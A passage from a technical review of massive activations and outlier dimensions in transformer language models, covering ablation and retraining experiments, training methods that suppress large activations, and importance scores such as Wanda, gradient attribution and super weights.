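They also zeroed the largest activations in trained models and attacked the models with small input changes designed to alter the prediction. The GPT model in the table is small and was trained on Shakespeare.

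| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack | Boundaries nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| GPT | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| GPT | Random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia-160M | Largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia-160M | Random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations made both models much easier to attack, and an image classifier showed the same pattern. But the removal also damaged their ordinary accuracy. A damaged model may assign lower probability to its answers in general, so a weak attack would change more of them even if large activations had no protective role. Holding the activations at their means would be a better test, since it would keep them large without damaging accuracy.

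The theory also has a gap, because Fahradyan and colleagues proved their result for networks without attention or normalization. In those networks, a larger activation can always push the input farther from the boundaries. RMSNorm limits this effect by capping the normalized activation at $\sqrt{d}$. It may still protect the model in another way, because a large activation increases the divisor, which shrinks small changes in other values. In the worked example, a change of 0.1 in an ordinary value reaches the next block as 0.0025, compared with 0.2 if the large activation were absent. This would protect only the tokens that have a large activation. In the Pythia models every token had one, which makes these activations more like outlier dimensions than like the massive activations in LLaMA2. It is an open question whether models such as LLaMA2 get any protection.

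Some roles of large activations may not show up in ablations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes massive activations as regulating the gradients used to adjust a model's parameters during training. If that were their only role, removing them from a trained model would do no harm.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

In all three accounts, the effect of a large activation depends on its size relative to the rest of its hidden state, and extra size stops mattering once it dominates that state. None of them describes the activation as information about the text. All three could be correct, since the bias account is mostly about massive activations at a few tokens, while much of the evidence for the other two comes from values that are large at most tokens.

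They do make different predictions about some interventions:

| Intervention | Implicit bias | Rescaling | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the activation but keep the original divisor | Severe damage | Little damage | Easier to attack |
| Hold the activation at its mean | No damage | Damage, if the rescaling varies between tokens | No easier to attack |
| Zero the activation but give each head its usual sink key and value | Full recovery | Damage remains | Accuracy recovers, but the model stays easier to attack |

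Some of the results already described come close to these tests. Replacing the massive activations in LLaMA2 with their means did no damage, as the bias account predicts. Hiding dimension 2100 in LLaMA2-13B without changing the divisor did severe damage, which also favors that account. There is less evidence about outlier dimensions. Zani's clipping experiment showed that their variation matters in RecurrentGemma-2B, but it could be rescaling the other values or carrying information directly.

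### A contrast from robot control

In *Acting through Registers*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced large activations through a system that controls robots. One transformer processes the camera image as 98 tokens, one per patch, and a second attends to those tokens to choose the robot's movements. In the first transformer's later layers, a few tokens had hidden states with norms about ten times as large as the rest.

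The outlier tokens' vectors were no larger than those of ordinary tokens by the time they reached the second network, after normalization and the projections that produce keys and values. Zhang and colleagues then hid one token at a time from the second network and measured how much the planned movement changed. Hiding an outlier token still had a consistent effect, even when its patch of the image showed nothing relevant to the task. Hiding a token removes everything it holds, so this test doesn't isolate the contribution of the large values. The outlier typically ranked around 15th of the 98 tokens by effect, and hiding normal-sized tokens that covered the objects the robot had to handle often changed the movement more.

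## Training models without very large activations

Ablation can show what a trained model relies on but not whether it had to develop that way, because the remaining parameters were learned with the large activation present and don't adjust to its removal. To test whether large activations are needed at all, researchers train a model in a way that keeps its activations small and compare it with a normally trained one.

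### The difference between ablation and retraining

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the normal model and $\theta'$ those of a model whose training kept activation $a$ small. The two tests measure different costs:

$$\text{ablation cost} = L_\theta(do(a \leftarrow 0)) - L_\theta \qquad\qquad \text{retraining cost} = L_{\theta'} - L_\theta$$

Ablation changes one value and holds every parameter fixed, while retraining lets every parameter adapt. If ablating a large value makes the model perform much worse, but a model retrained without such values performs about as well as the original, then the original model uses the large value for something it could have learned to do another way.

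BERT has already supplied one example, since removing its outlier dimensions did far less damage before fine-tuning than after it.

*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) compared removing blocks from a trained network with training a network without them, but it used convolutional networks that label each position of a genome, not language models. On simulated genomes, removing the blocks appeared to hurt performance 8.3 times as much as training without them, and on real genomes 16.1 times as much. The blocks contained normalization layers that averaged over the whole sequence, so removing them also cut off information about distant positions. A network trained without the blocks got that information through its remaining layers. When the normalization worked on each position separately, as RMSNorm does, the two effects were nearly equal. These multiples therefore don't apply to language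 models, but removing a component there still affects more than that component, because zeroing a massive activation also changes the divisor for every other value at that token.

Training a model to have smaller activations requires changing something else, such as the architecture or optimizer, so a drop in performance might come from that change instead of the missing large values. If performance doesn't drop, the result is easier to interpret, unless the change also improves the model in some unrelated way and hides a loss.

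### Five ways to train a LLaMA model

Owen and colleagues trained versions of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 100 billion tokens each, using three methods and two combinations of them.

Explicit key and value biases give each attention head an extra key $k'$ and an extra value vector $v'$, which the model learns during training:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \;\; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

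A head can send its spare attention to this artificial token, so in principle no real token has to become an attention sink.

Target Variance Rescaling rescales the weight matrices during training to keep their standard deviation near a target, here 0.01. This limits how large a value any block can output.

Dynamic Tanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each activation separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x_j) = \gamma_j \tanh(\alpha x_j) + \beta_j$$

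Here $\alpha$, $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are learned. With $\alpha = 1$, the hyperbolic tangent turns an activation of 3 into 0.995 and one of 2,600 into 1, so a very large activation produces almost the same output as a moderate one. It turns an activation of 0.5 into 0.46 regardless of the other activations, so a very large value can no longer shrink the rest of the hidden state.

The table shows the largest and median activations on one short text, with accuracy averaged over seven tests of reasoning and knowledge.

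| Training method | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,800 | 50.3% |
| Key and value biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 490 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% |
| Target Variance Rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 52.5% |
| Biases and rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 230 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh and rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% |

The model with both Dynamic Tanh and rescaling reaches 50.3% accuracy, the same as the standard model, without activations above 1,000. Its largest activation is about a thirtieth of the standard model's.

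But rescaling alone raised accuracy by 2.2 points, so the model with only rescaling is also a relevant baseline. Adding Dynamic Tanh to rescaling brought accuracy back down from 52.5% to 50.3%. The missing large values could have caused this loss, but so could Dynamic Tanh itself, which also required a different weight initialization. Adding key and value biases to rescaling is a better test of whether the large values matter. That model has no massive activations by the usual rule, and it scored only half a point less than the model with rescaling alone. The table doesn't include the spread across repeated runs, so half a point may be noise.

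Two of the methods reduce either the absolute size of the largest activation or its size relative to the median, but not both. Rescaling made the largest activation much smaller but left it more than 1,000 times the median. Key and value biases left the largest activation slightly higher and roughly quadrupled the median, so the ratio fell to about 490, below the threshold of 1,000. Owen and colleagues still count this model as having massive activations, although it does not meet their own definition.

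The biases had worked better in GPT-2. Owen and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that the biases greatly reduce GPT-2's largest activations, but throughout training, the model with biases scored worse than the model without them on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Earlier work missed this because it judged the method only by validation loss.

Attention stayed concentrated on a few tokens under every method. The artificial token took over much of the attention in GPT-2, but in LLaMA it did so only from layer 3 to layer 6, after which attention returned to the BOS token. Dynamic Tanh weakened the concentration but did not remove it, even though the models that used it had no massive activations and no RMSNorm to turn such an activation into a constant vector.

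### The same question at seven billion parameters

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues ran similar tests on models with seven billion parameters, also trained on 100 billion tokens. Some tests changed the normalization. Others added a gate, which multiplies the output of attention by learned factors and can therefore reduce a head's output directly.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
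|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Normalize each block's output as well as its input | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Normalize outputs, and inputs only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the hidden state | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |

Perplexity barely changed while the peak activation ranged from 92 to 3,818. This is stronger evidence than the LLaMA-1B results that a model can do without very large activations, because the models are larger and several unrelated changes led to the same outcome. Dynamic Tanh slightly lowered accuracy in LLaMA-1B, but it did not worsen perplexity here. The table doesn't list medians, so it doesn't show how far the remaining peaks are above a typical activation.

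The normalization changes made the largest activations much smaller but kept the attention sinks, while a gate that responds to the hidden state removed both. This fits the account that sinks let a head do nothing, since a head that can close its gate for a particular input doesn't need a sink or the large activation that produces it. A fixed gate can't respond to the input, and the model with one kept its sinks, with a peak activation half as large.

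Normalizing block outputs doesn't guarantee small activations. The Gemma-3 models also normalize their block outputs, yet they have the largest peaks in the survey by Chen and colleagues. Owen and colleagues cite a diagnosis that attributes those peaks to the output normalization itself. Presumably the learned constants applied after the normalization can grow large enough to produce huge values.

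Released models point the same way as these experiments. The Qwen3.5 family, for example, has peaks of only about 100 to 1,000.

### Separate fixes for the first token and for outlier dimensions

An earlier paper, *From Attention to Activation*, treats attention to the first token and outlier dimensions as unrelated problems with different causes. It blames the first on softmax, which forces every head to distribute exactly 100% of its attention even when no token is relevant. Its remedy adds 1 to the denominator:

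$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The shares can now add up to less than 1. If all the scores are strongly negative, the head attends to almost nothing. The change has the same effect as adding a token with a score of zero and a value vector of zeros, so it is a simpler variant of the key and value biases.

According to the paper, outlier dimensions arise because Adam uses a separate step size for each parameter. The paper replaces Adam with OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back, so the separate step sizes no longer line up with the model's dimensions.

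The paper tested each remedy alone and both together. The table shows results for models with 130 million parameters, and the largest activation is averaged over layers. The last column is the share of cases in which a head attended most to the first token.

| Model | Change | Largest at first token | Largest at other tokens | Perplexity | First token attended most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 7,018 | 1,015 | 22.9 | 52.7% |
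| GPT-2 | Softmax-1 | 1,134 | 968 | 22.7 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 4,285 | 433 | 23.1 | 42.4% |
| GPT-2 | Both | 318 | 262 | 22.8 | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 | None | 4,623 | 1,627 | 17.4 | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 | Softmax-1 | 1,340 | 1,230 | 17.2 | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam | 4,686 | 1,629 | 17.4 | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 | Both | 161 | 157 | 17.3 | 1.7% |

The GPT-2 results support the idea that there are two problems, which match the distinction between massive activations and outlier dimensions. Softmax-1 removed most of the excess at the first token but barely changed the other tokens. OrthoAdam more than halved the values at the other tokens but left a peak of over 4,000 at the first.

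The Llama results don't fit as well with the idea that the two problems are unrelated. If they were, OrthoAdam should have reduced the outlier dimensions with or without softmax-1. OrthoAdam alone had no effect in Llama, but adding it to softmax-1 cut the peaks from more than 1,200 to about 160.

In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two remedies together reduced the first-token peak from 56,798 to 182 and left perplexity at about 13.4. A value of 182 is still above the absolute threshold for massive activations. But the model's kurtosis was 3.1, almost the same as a normal distribution's, and in a normal distribution the largest of a few thousand values is usually three to four standard deviations from the mean. A typical activation in this model must therefore be in the tens, so the largest ones are not outliers.

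### What later work found about the optimizer

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimizer contributes to very large activations, and results from other optimizers partly support this. In the GPT-2 tests above, plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all parameters, gave a kurtosis of 3.2. It also gave a much worse perplexity, 33.4 instead of 26.6, even though the model trained for eight times as long.

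He and colleagues got a similar benefit without the loss in performance. They trained models with 125 million parameters using SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated coordinates learned from the gradients. Switching from Adam to SOAP at the same learning rate reduced kurtosis (in their version, where 1 means no outliers) from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80.

The optimizer is only part of the cause, however. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters using Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and has no separate step size for each parameter. Excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution, was 1,575 with Muon, only slightly lower than the 1,819 with Adam.

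Park and colleagues then made two more changes. They gave RMSNorm a single learned constant in place of one per dimension, and they added a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread large values over many dimensions. Excess kurtosis stayed at 67 or more with either change alone, but fell to 0.04 with both. The model with both changes averaged 41.4 on ten tests, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model, and had slightly better perplexity. The outliers did not return when Park and colleagues extended training from 100 billion tokens to a trillion. The model still had attention sinks.

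OrthoAdam depends on the same change to normalization. When *From Attention to Activation* restored one learned constant per dimension, kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 381. So outliers can arise from anything in training that treats the dimensions differently, and removing one cause may do little while another remains.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* explains in more detail how Adam sustains large values. Weight decay constantly shrinks the weights that write to a dimension, so the dimension stays large only if gradient updates offset the shrinkage. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradient was only about a hundredth of the size needed. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, which amplifies small but persistent gradients, and after this step the updates exceeded the decay.

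The strength of weight decay, $\lambda$, also affects the activation's size. In a model with 51 million parameters, the peak was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the decay would halve it. The dimension in which the activation appears depends partly on the random seed, since three Pythia-410M models that differed only in their seed had no dimension in common among their top three. If a training setting can change the activation's size and a seed can change its location, neither is likely to reflect something specific that the model has learned about language.

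### Evidence that models need the large values

Other results suggest that standard models need something that large activations provide. Qiu and colleagues report that removing normalization eliminates outliers but worsens performance or stability, whereas adding gates reduces outliers without harming either. In their clipping experiments, the model with gated attention also tolerated a much tighter limit than the standard one.

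He et al. trained models without the usual normalization layers, but they had to replace some of what those layers do. They normalized only the queries and keys, and scaled down what each block adds to the hidden state. Training became unstable without some control on the attention scores. At seven billion parameters, their model matched the loss of a standard model while keeping kurtosis below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard model. This run covered only six billion tokens.

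These findings are compatible with the successful runs described above. A standard transformer seems to need large activations because it has no other good way to reduce a head's output or rescale a hidden state, so models that have another way don't need them.

### A channel designed to make the pattern unnecessary

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) challenges this view most directly. In a standard transformer, the hidden state serves both as working memory and as the source of the final prediction. The paper considers whether massive activations are a workaround for the conflict between these roles, providing a stable place that later blocks won't overwrite. If so, giving the model a protected place for its answer should make them unnecessary.

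The test model has two streams in place of one. Blocks can write to the scratch stream $D$ and erase from it. They can only add to the protected stream $C$:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

Here $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned transformation that starts as the identity, so it initially copies its input unchanged. Each block reads mostly from $D$, and by the end of training the model predicts from $C$ alone.

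Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. For each dimension, the analysis averaged the magnitude over all tokens, and then divided the largest of these averages by the median. It also recorded how often the same dimension was the largest across layers, and how much larger that dimension was at the first token than on average. These are the results for the larger models:

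| Model and stream | Ratio to median | Layers where the same dimension is largest | First token relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 92% | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Two streams, protected | 7.0 | 58% | 3.36 |
| Two streams, protected, with a stronger penalty on writing | 6.3 | 96% | 4.69 |
| Two streams, scratch | 17.8 | 50% | 2.63 |

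The protected stream developed an outlier in a fixed dimension, largest at the first token. Strengthening the penalty on writing to the stream sixfold made this pattern more pronounced. Vemula concludes that earlier work reduced only the magnitude of massive activations, and that their structure (a fixed dimension and a preference for the first token) comes back because the model uses it.

Owen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Park and colleagues all found that attention still concentrated on a few tokens after the large values were gone, so a small peak doesn't mean that the model has stopped treating those tokens specially. The persistence of this attention pattern also supports the case against treating an activation's size as a measure of its importance.

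The experiment is weaker evidence that the structure is necessary. The protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a transformation that starts as a copy, and the outlier was in dimension 22 in both streams, so it may have been copied rather than rebuilt because the final prediction needed it. The blocks also still read mostly from the scratch stream. If massive activations arise because attention uses them, as the evidence on sinks suggests, a separate channel for the answer would not remove the reason for them.

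The standard model is also a poor example of the massive activations the test was meant to eliminate. Its largest dimension was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it an outlier dimension instead. The first-token pattern was therefore absent from the standard model and appeared with the new design. The model with normalized queries and keys had neither a high ratio nor a first-token preference in its largest dimension. All the 290-million-parameter models had nearly the same perplexity, between 55.4 and 57.7.

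Vemula acknowledges that the activations were modest in size, which further limits the result. In the protected stream, they were 3 to 5 times as large at the first token as on average. A LLaMA2-7B dimension with a value of 2,600 at the first of 4,096 tokens and 0.2 at the rest would be about 3,000 times as large. Vemula also trained only one model per configuration. The larger models predicted text worse than the smaller ones, whose perplexity was about 41, so the larger models may have had too little training for the usual pattern to develop.

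Vemula did not ablate the outlier in the protected stream. Replacing it with zero and with its mean would show whether the model relies on it. Repeating the experiment with a gate on each attention head would show whether the outlier still appears when heads have another way to do nothing.

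## Estimating importance with weights and gradients as well as size

Ablating every activation in a trained model would take far too long, so researchers need a quick estimate of which ones to test. Size is the quickest estimate to compute, but it doesn't account for the weights that later layers apply to the activation. If those weights are close to zero, even a huge activation has very little effect.

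### Activation size times outgoing weight

A matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into $y = Wx$. The activation $x_j$ contributes $x_j$ times column $j$ of the matrix, so setting it to zero changes $y$ by a vector of length

$$s_j = |x_j|\,\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert_2$$

where the second factor is the length of column $j$.

Suppose the vector entering the last matrix of a feed-forward block contains activations of 1,000 and 2, and the matrix columns they multiply have lengths of 0.001 and 1. Multiplying each activation's size by its column's length gives scores of 1 and 2, so zeroing the activation of 2 changes the block's output twice as much as zeroing the activation of 1,000.

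Real models can have weights this uneven. Qiu and colleagues found a learned constant of 0.004 for one outlier dimension, which has the same effect as making that dimension's column 250 times shorter.

The score is exact only for values that are multiplied directly by a matrix, as in the example. For values in the hidden state, it ignores the change in RMSNorm's divisor.

It also treats activations one at a time. If two activations are both 5 and their columns are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), zeroing either one changes the output by 5, but zeroing both changes nothing because their contributions already cancel. For a set $A$ of activations, the squared change is

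$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j \in A} x_j W_{:,j} \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{j \in A} s_j^2 + \sum_{\substack{i,j \in A \\ i \neq j}} x_i x_j\,(W_{:,i}\cdot W_{:,j})$$

The second sum is always zero only if the columns are perpendicular to each other.

### The Wanda pruning score

The best-known score of this kind ranks weights instead of activations. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

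$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ at every token of a sample text. Suppose a neuron adds up two inputs, 50 and 1, with weights of 0.1 and 2, so the inputs contribute 5 and 2. Pruning by weight size would delete the weight of 0.1 and lose the larger contribution, while Wanda would delete the weight of 2.

*Super-Tuning* (Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik, 2026) shows that the square of this score exactly equals the squared change in the layer's output when one weight is set to zero. But pruning removes many weights at once, so their contributions can cancel or add up. The score also doesn't measure how the change affects later layers.

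In the original experiments, removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 59.99% to 54.21% with Wanda and to 46.94% with pruning by weight size alone. Some of Wanda's advantage may come from comparing each weight only with others that feed the same output. Sun and colleagues found that this grouping also helps when pruning by weight size.

Results on newer models are mixed. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, measured perplexity on WikiText after pruning three small models:

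| Model | Weights removed | Intact | Pruned by Wanda | Pruned by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 17.7 | 53.1 | 2,583 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 410 | 489 | 2,359 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50% | 410 | 904 | 303,290 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 64.2 | 286 | 93.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 64.2 | 822 | 333 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% | 64.2 | 9,315 | 4,472 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 64.2 | 34,020 | Above 1,000,000 |

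Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda does better in every model, but in Gemma 3 1B it does worse until half the weights are removed. The Gemma results deserve less trust than the Llama result. Owen and colleagues measured perplexities of about 8 and 10 for the intact Gemma models, so Borobia and colleagues' test setup probably didn't suit those models.

Wanda's advantage over weight size alone is evidence that activation size carries useful information, because Wanda also uses activation size. But this evidence is probably more about outlier dimensions than massive activations. If a normalized dimension is 64 at one token and 1 at the other 4,095 tokens, its norm over the text is only 1.4 times what it would be without the large value. A dimension that is large at most tokens has a much larger norm, which raises its weights' scores far more.

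A score that works well for choosing which weights to remove may work poorly for other purposes. Ilin and colleagues fine-tuned small sets of weights on math problems, and training those with low scores often worked well. In Llama-3-8B, training the weights with the lowest Wanda scores gave 72.7% accuracy, while training the smallest weights, chosen without activation data, gave 79.0%. These results come from single training runs.

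### Dropping the smallest activations

Size alone works well for finding activations that *don't* matter. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, set the smallest activations to zero at the input to every attention and feed-forward matrix, which lets the hardware skip the corresponding weights. This is how perplexity on WikiText changed:

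| Activations set to zero | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-70B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.07 | 3.12 | 5.87 | 4.92 |
| 25% | 5.09 | 3.13 | 5.94 | 5.01 |
| 40% | 5.22 | 3.25 | 6.21 | 5.13 |
| 50% | 5.43 | 3.50 | 6.67 | 5.31 |
| 65% | 6.62 | 4.28 | 9.06 | 6.23 |

Removing the smallest quarter of activations does almost no harm, and removing the smallest half does fairly little, partly because small values make up little of the activation vector's squared length. Liu and colleagues found that activations entering the attention and feed-forward blocks roughly follow a normal distribution. In such a distribution, the smallest quarter of the values holds about 0.8% of the squared length and the smallest half about 7%, whereas a random half would hold about 50%. As the researchers acknowledge, a small value can still matter if its weights are large enough, but this doesn't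 seem to happen often enough to do much harm.

The experiment can't show whether the largest activations matter most, because it never removes them. It also leaves out the tokens where massive activations usually occur. Editing the first tokens of a text caused most of the damage, which the researchers link to attention sinks, so they edited only the second half of the input in these tests. Small size may therefore be a less reliable sign of unimportance at the first tokens than elsewhere.

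*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes this kind of test with a single number, critical sparsity, the largest share of activations that can be removed while the model keeps at least 99% of its performance. Its rule keeps the largest values in a vector until they make up a chosen fraction of the total magnitude. With a fraction of 75%, the vector (9, 1, 1, 1) keeps only the 9. A single outlier can reach the chosen fraction by itself, so the rule removes more values from vectors that contain one.

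In *WINA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether using weights improves the choice of which activations to zero. They ranked activations by $|x_j|\,\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert_2$ instead of $|x_j|$ and zeroed the lowest-scoring ones. Before doing this, they transformed the model so that the columns of its matrices were perpendicular, which leaves its function unchanged and removes the cancellation problem described above. As a control, they also applied the size-only method to the transformed model. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of commonsense reasoning.

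| Model | Activations set to zero | Size alone | Size alone, transformed model | Size times weight, transformed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (intact: 69.72%) | 25% | 69.52% | 69.70% | 69.59% |
| | 40% | 68.65% | 69.11% | 69.09% |
| | 50% | 67.58% | 67.97% | 68.79% |
| | 65% | 61.07% | 63.05% | 65.14% |
| Llama-3-8B (intact: 72.99%) | 25% | 72.82% | 72.91% | 73.09% |
| | 40% | 71.60% | 72.05% | 72.43% |
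| | 50% | 70.03% | 70.36% | 71.05% |
| | 65% | 62.02% | 63.52% | 65.63% |

At 65%, the full method beats size alone by about four points in both models, but only about two of those points come from the weights, and the rest come from the transformation. At 25%, the weights make almost no difference. The weights help most when the method has to choose among medium-sized values, since the smallest ones are safe to drop under either ranking.

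The gap was larger on harder tests in Phi-4. With 65% of activations zeroed, using the weights as well as size to estimate importance raised accuracy on the MMLU exam from 65.2% to 70.1% and the score on a coding test from 32.3% to 41.5%. These comparisons include no test of size alone on the transformed model, so the weights may account for only part of the gains.

### Activation change times gradient

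The length of a column describes only the next matrix. To estimate an activation's effect on the final prediction, researchers can use the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error $L$ changes as the activation changes. Replacing an activation $a$ with $v$ should change the error by approximately

$$L(do(a \leftarrow v)) - L \approx (v - a)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

If an activation of 1,000 has a gradient of 0.0001, zeroing it should lower the error by 0.1. If an activation of 2 has a gradient of −0.5, zeroing it should raise the error by 1. The smaller activation again matters more, and the gradient estimate, unlike the weight score, also shows whether zeroing an activation lowers or raises the error.

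One backward pass gives the gradients for all activations. Measuring the activations' effects directly would take a separate run for each one.

Interpretability researchers call this method attribution patching and usually take $v$ from a similar prompt. Its accuracy varies a lot. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and actual effects for the connections between a model's components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the actual effects and were about twice as large as those effects.

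Changing the backward pass can make gradient-based estimates much more accurate. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar (2025) estimated the effects of feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large on the task of identifying who received something. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.006 with ordinary gradients and 0.956 with modified ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* explains that the modified method multiplies the same change in activation by a different gradient. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass treats some quantities, such as the divisor in RMSNorm, as constants.

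### Why gradients fail on massive activations

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but zeroing a massive activation is a very large one. The gradient can therefore be a poor estimate of the effect of zeroing, as in the earlier example of a hidden state with one value of 2,600 and 4,095 values of 0.5.

Let $a$ be the large value and $R$ the sum of the squares of all the others, here about 1,024. When $a$ becomes zero, the divisor shrinks and every other normalized value grows by the factor

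$$\text{actual} = \sqrt{\frac{a^2 + R}{R}} \qquad\qquad \text{linear estimate} = 1 + \frac{a^2}{a^2 + R}$$

For $a = 2{,}600$, the other values grow about 81-fold, but the linear estimate is that they double. The estimated growth never exceeds a factor of 2, however large $a$ is.

The estimate for the large value itself is even worse. Zeroing it lowers its normalized value from 64 to 0, but the estimated drop is only 0.01. The gradient is almost zero because, near 2,600, a small change in the raw value hardly affects the normalized one.

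| Large value, raw | Growth of other values, estimated | Growth of other values, actual | Loss of large normalized value, estimated | Loss of large normalized value, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09× | 1.05× | 17.4 | 19.1 |
| 32 | 1.50× | 1.41× | 22.6 | 45.3 |
| 100 | 1.91× | 3.3× | 5.7 | 61.0 |
| 260 | 1.99× | 8.2× | 0.9 | 63.5 |
| 2,600 | 2.00× | 81× | 0.01 | 64.0 |

The linear estimate is reasonable for a value of 10 but useless for one of 2,600. As the value grows past a certain size, the estimated loss shrinks while the actual loss levels off near its maximum. A gradient-based ranking could therefore put a massive activation near the bottom even if zeroing it would severely damage the model's performance. The calculation covers only one normalization step, but the gradient of the final error also passes through that step.

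The modified method fixes half of the problem by holding the divisor constant. Its estimate then includes the full loss of 64 but not the growth in the other values. The correlation of 0.956 came from swapping values between similar prompts. Such swaps would barely change a massive activation, so the correlation doesn't show that the method works for zeroing one.

Ordinary gradients estimate the effect of mean ablation much better than that of zero ablation, because mean ablation changes a massive activation far less. For example, if an activation of 2,600 falls by 141, a typical change for LLaMA2-7B's largest activation, the other normalized values grow by 5.7%, and the linear estimate from the gradient is 5.4%.

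Averaging gradients along the path from 2,600 to zero would give the exact answer with enough steps. But 61 of the 64 units disappear in the last 4% of that path, so ten evenly spaced steps could miss most of the change. LLaMA2-7B has only four massive activations, so it is easier to zero each one and measure the result.

### When gradient size misranks components

Gradients can also mislead in models where massive activations aren't the issue. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer lists. Each transformer had four layers, with four attention heads and one feed-forward block per layer, for 20 components in total.

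Ye ranked the components by the average size of the gradient for their weights, and again by the accuracy lost when each component's output was replaced with its mean. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for reversing, averaged over nine training runs, and 0.27 for sorting, averaged over ten. In one sorting run it was −0.18. Replacing the outputs with zero instead gave similar averages, 0.73 for reversing and 0.34 for sorting.

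On the sorting task, ranking heads by gradient size tended to place those in the second layer too high and those in the last layer too low. Gradients were about three times as large in the second layer as in the last, so a component's position in the network affected its rank regardless of its causal importance.

Redundancy explains part of the mismatch. Removing one of the overrated components from a sorting model lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that ratio compares the combined loss with the average loss from removing one component. The ratio to the sum of the individual losses is smaller.

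Removing components together also makes gradient size look better than the correlation suggests. When Ye removed the two most overrated components from each sorting model, accuracy fell by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated. Gradient size may have correctly identified components that were necessary as a group, even though none was essential on its own. On the reversing task, however, removing the underrated components lowered accuracy more, by 36.4 points compared with 10.1 for the overrated ones.

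Ye studied very small models and measured the size of a weight gradient, not activation change times gradient. The results are a reason for caution about using weight-gradient size as a shortcut for estimating importance, which is common, but the correlations may not carry over to large language models or to other gradient scores.

### Super weights

The size of a parameter and the size of an activation can lead to very different estimates of importance. The clearest evidence is super weights, single parameters whose removal wrecks a model.

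Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found them through activation spikes. A massive activation often appears when the last matrix of a feed-forward block multiplies an unusually large input by an unusually large weight:

$$y_j \approx W_{jk}\,x_k$$

The position of the largest input gives $k$, and the position of the largest output gives $j$. The search needs only one prompt. In Llama-7B, the input and output both spike in the third layer, at positions 7003 and 3968, which identifies a single weight. In LLaMA2-7B, the search finds a weight in the second layer that writes to dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions with massive activations.

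| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
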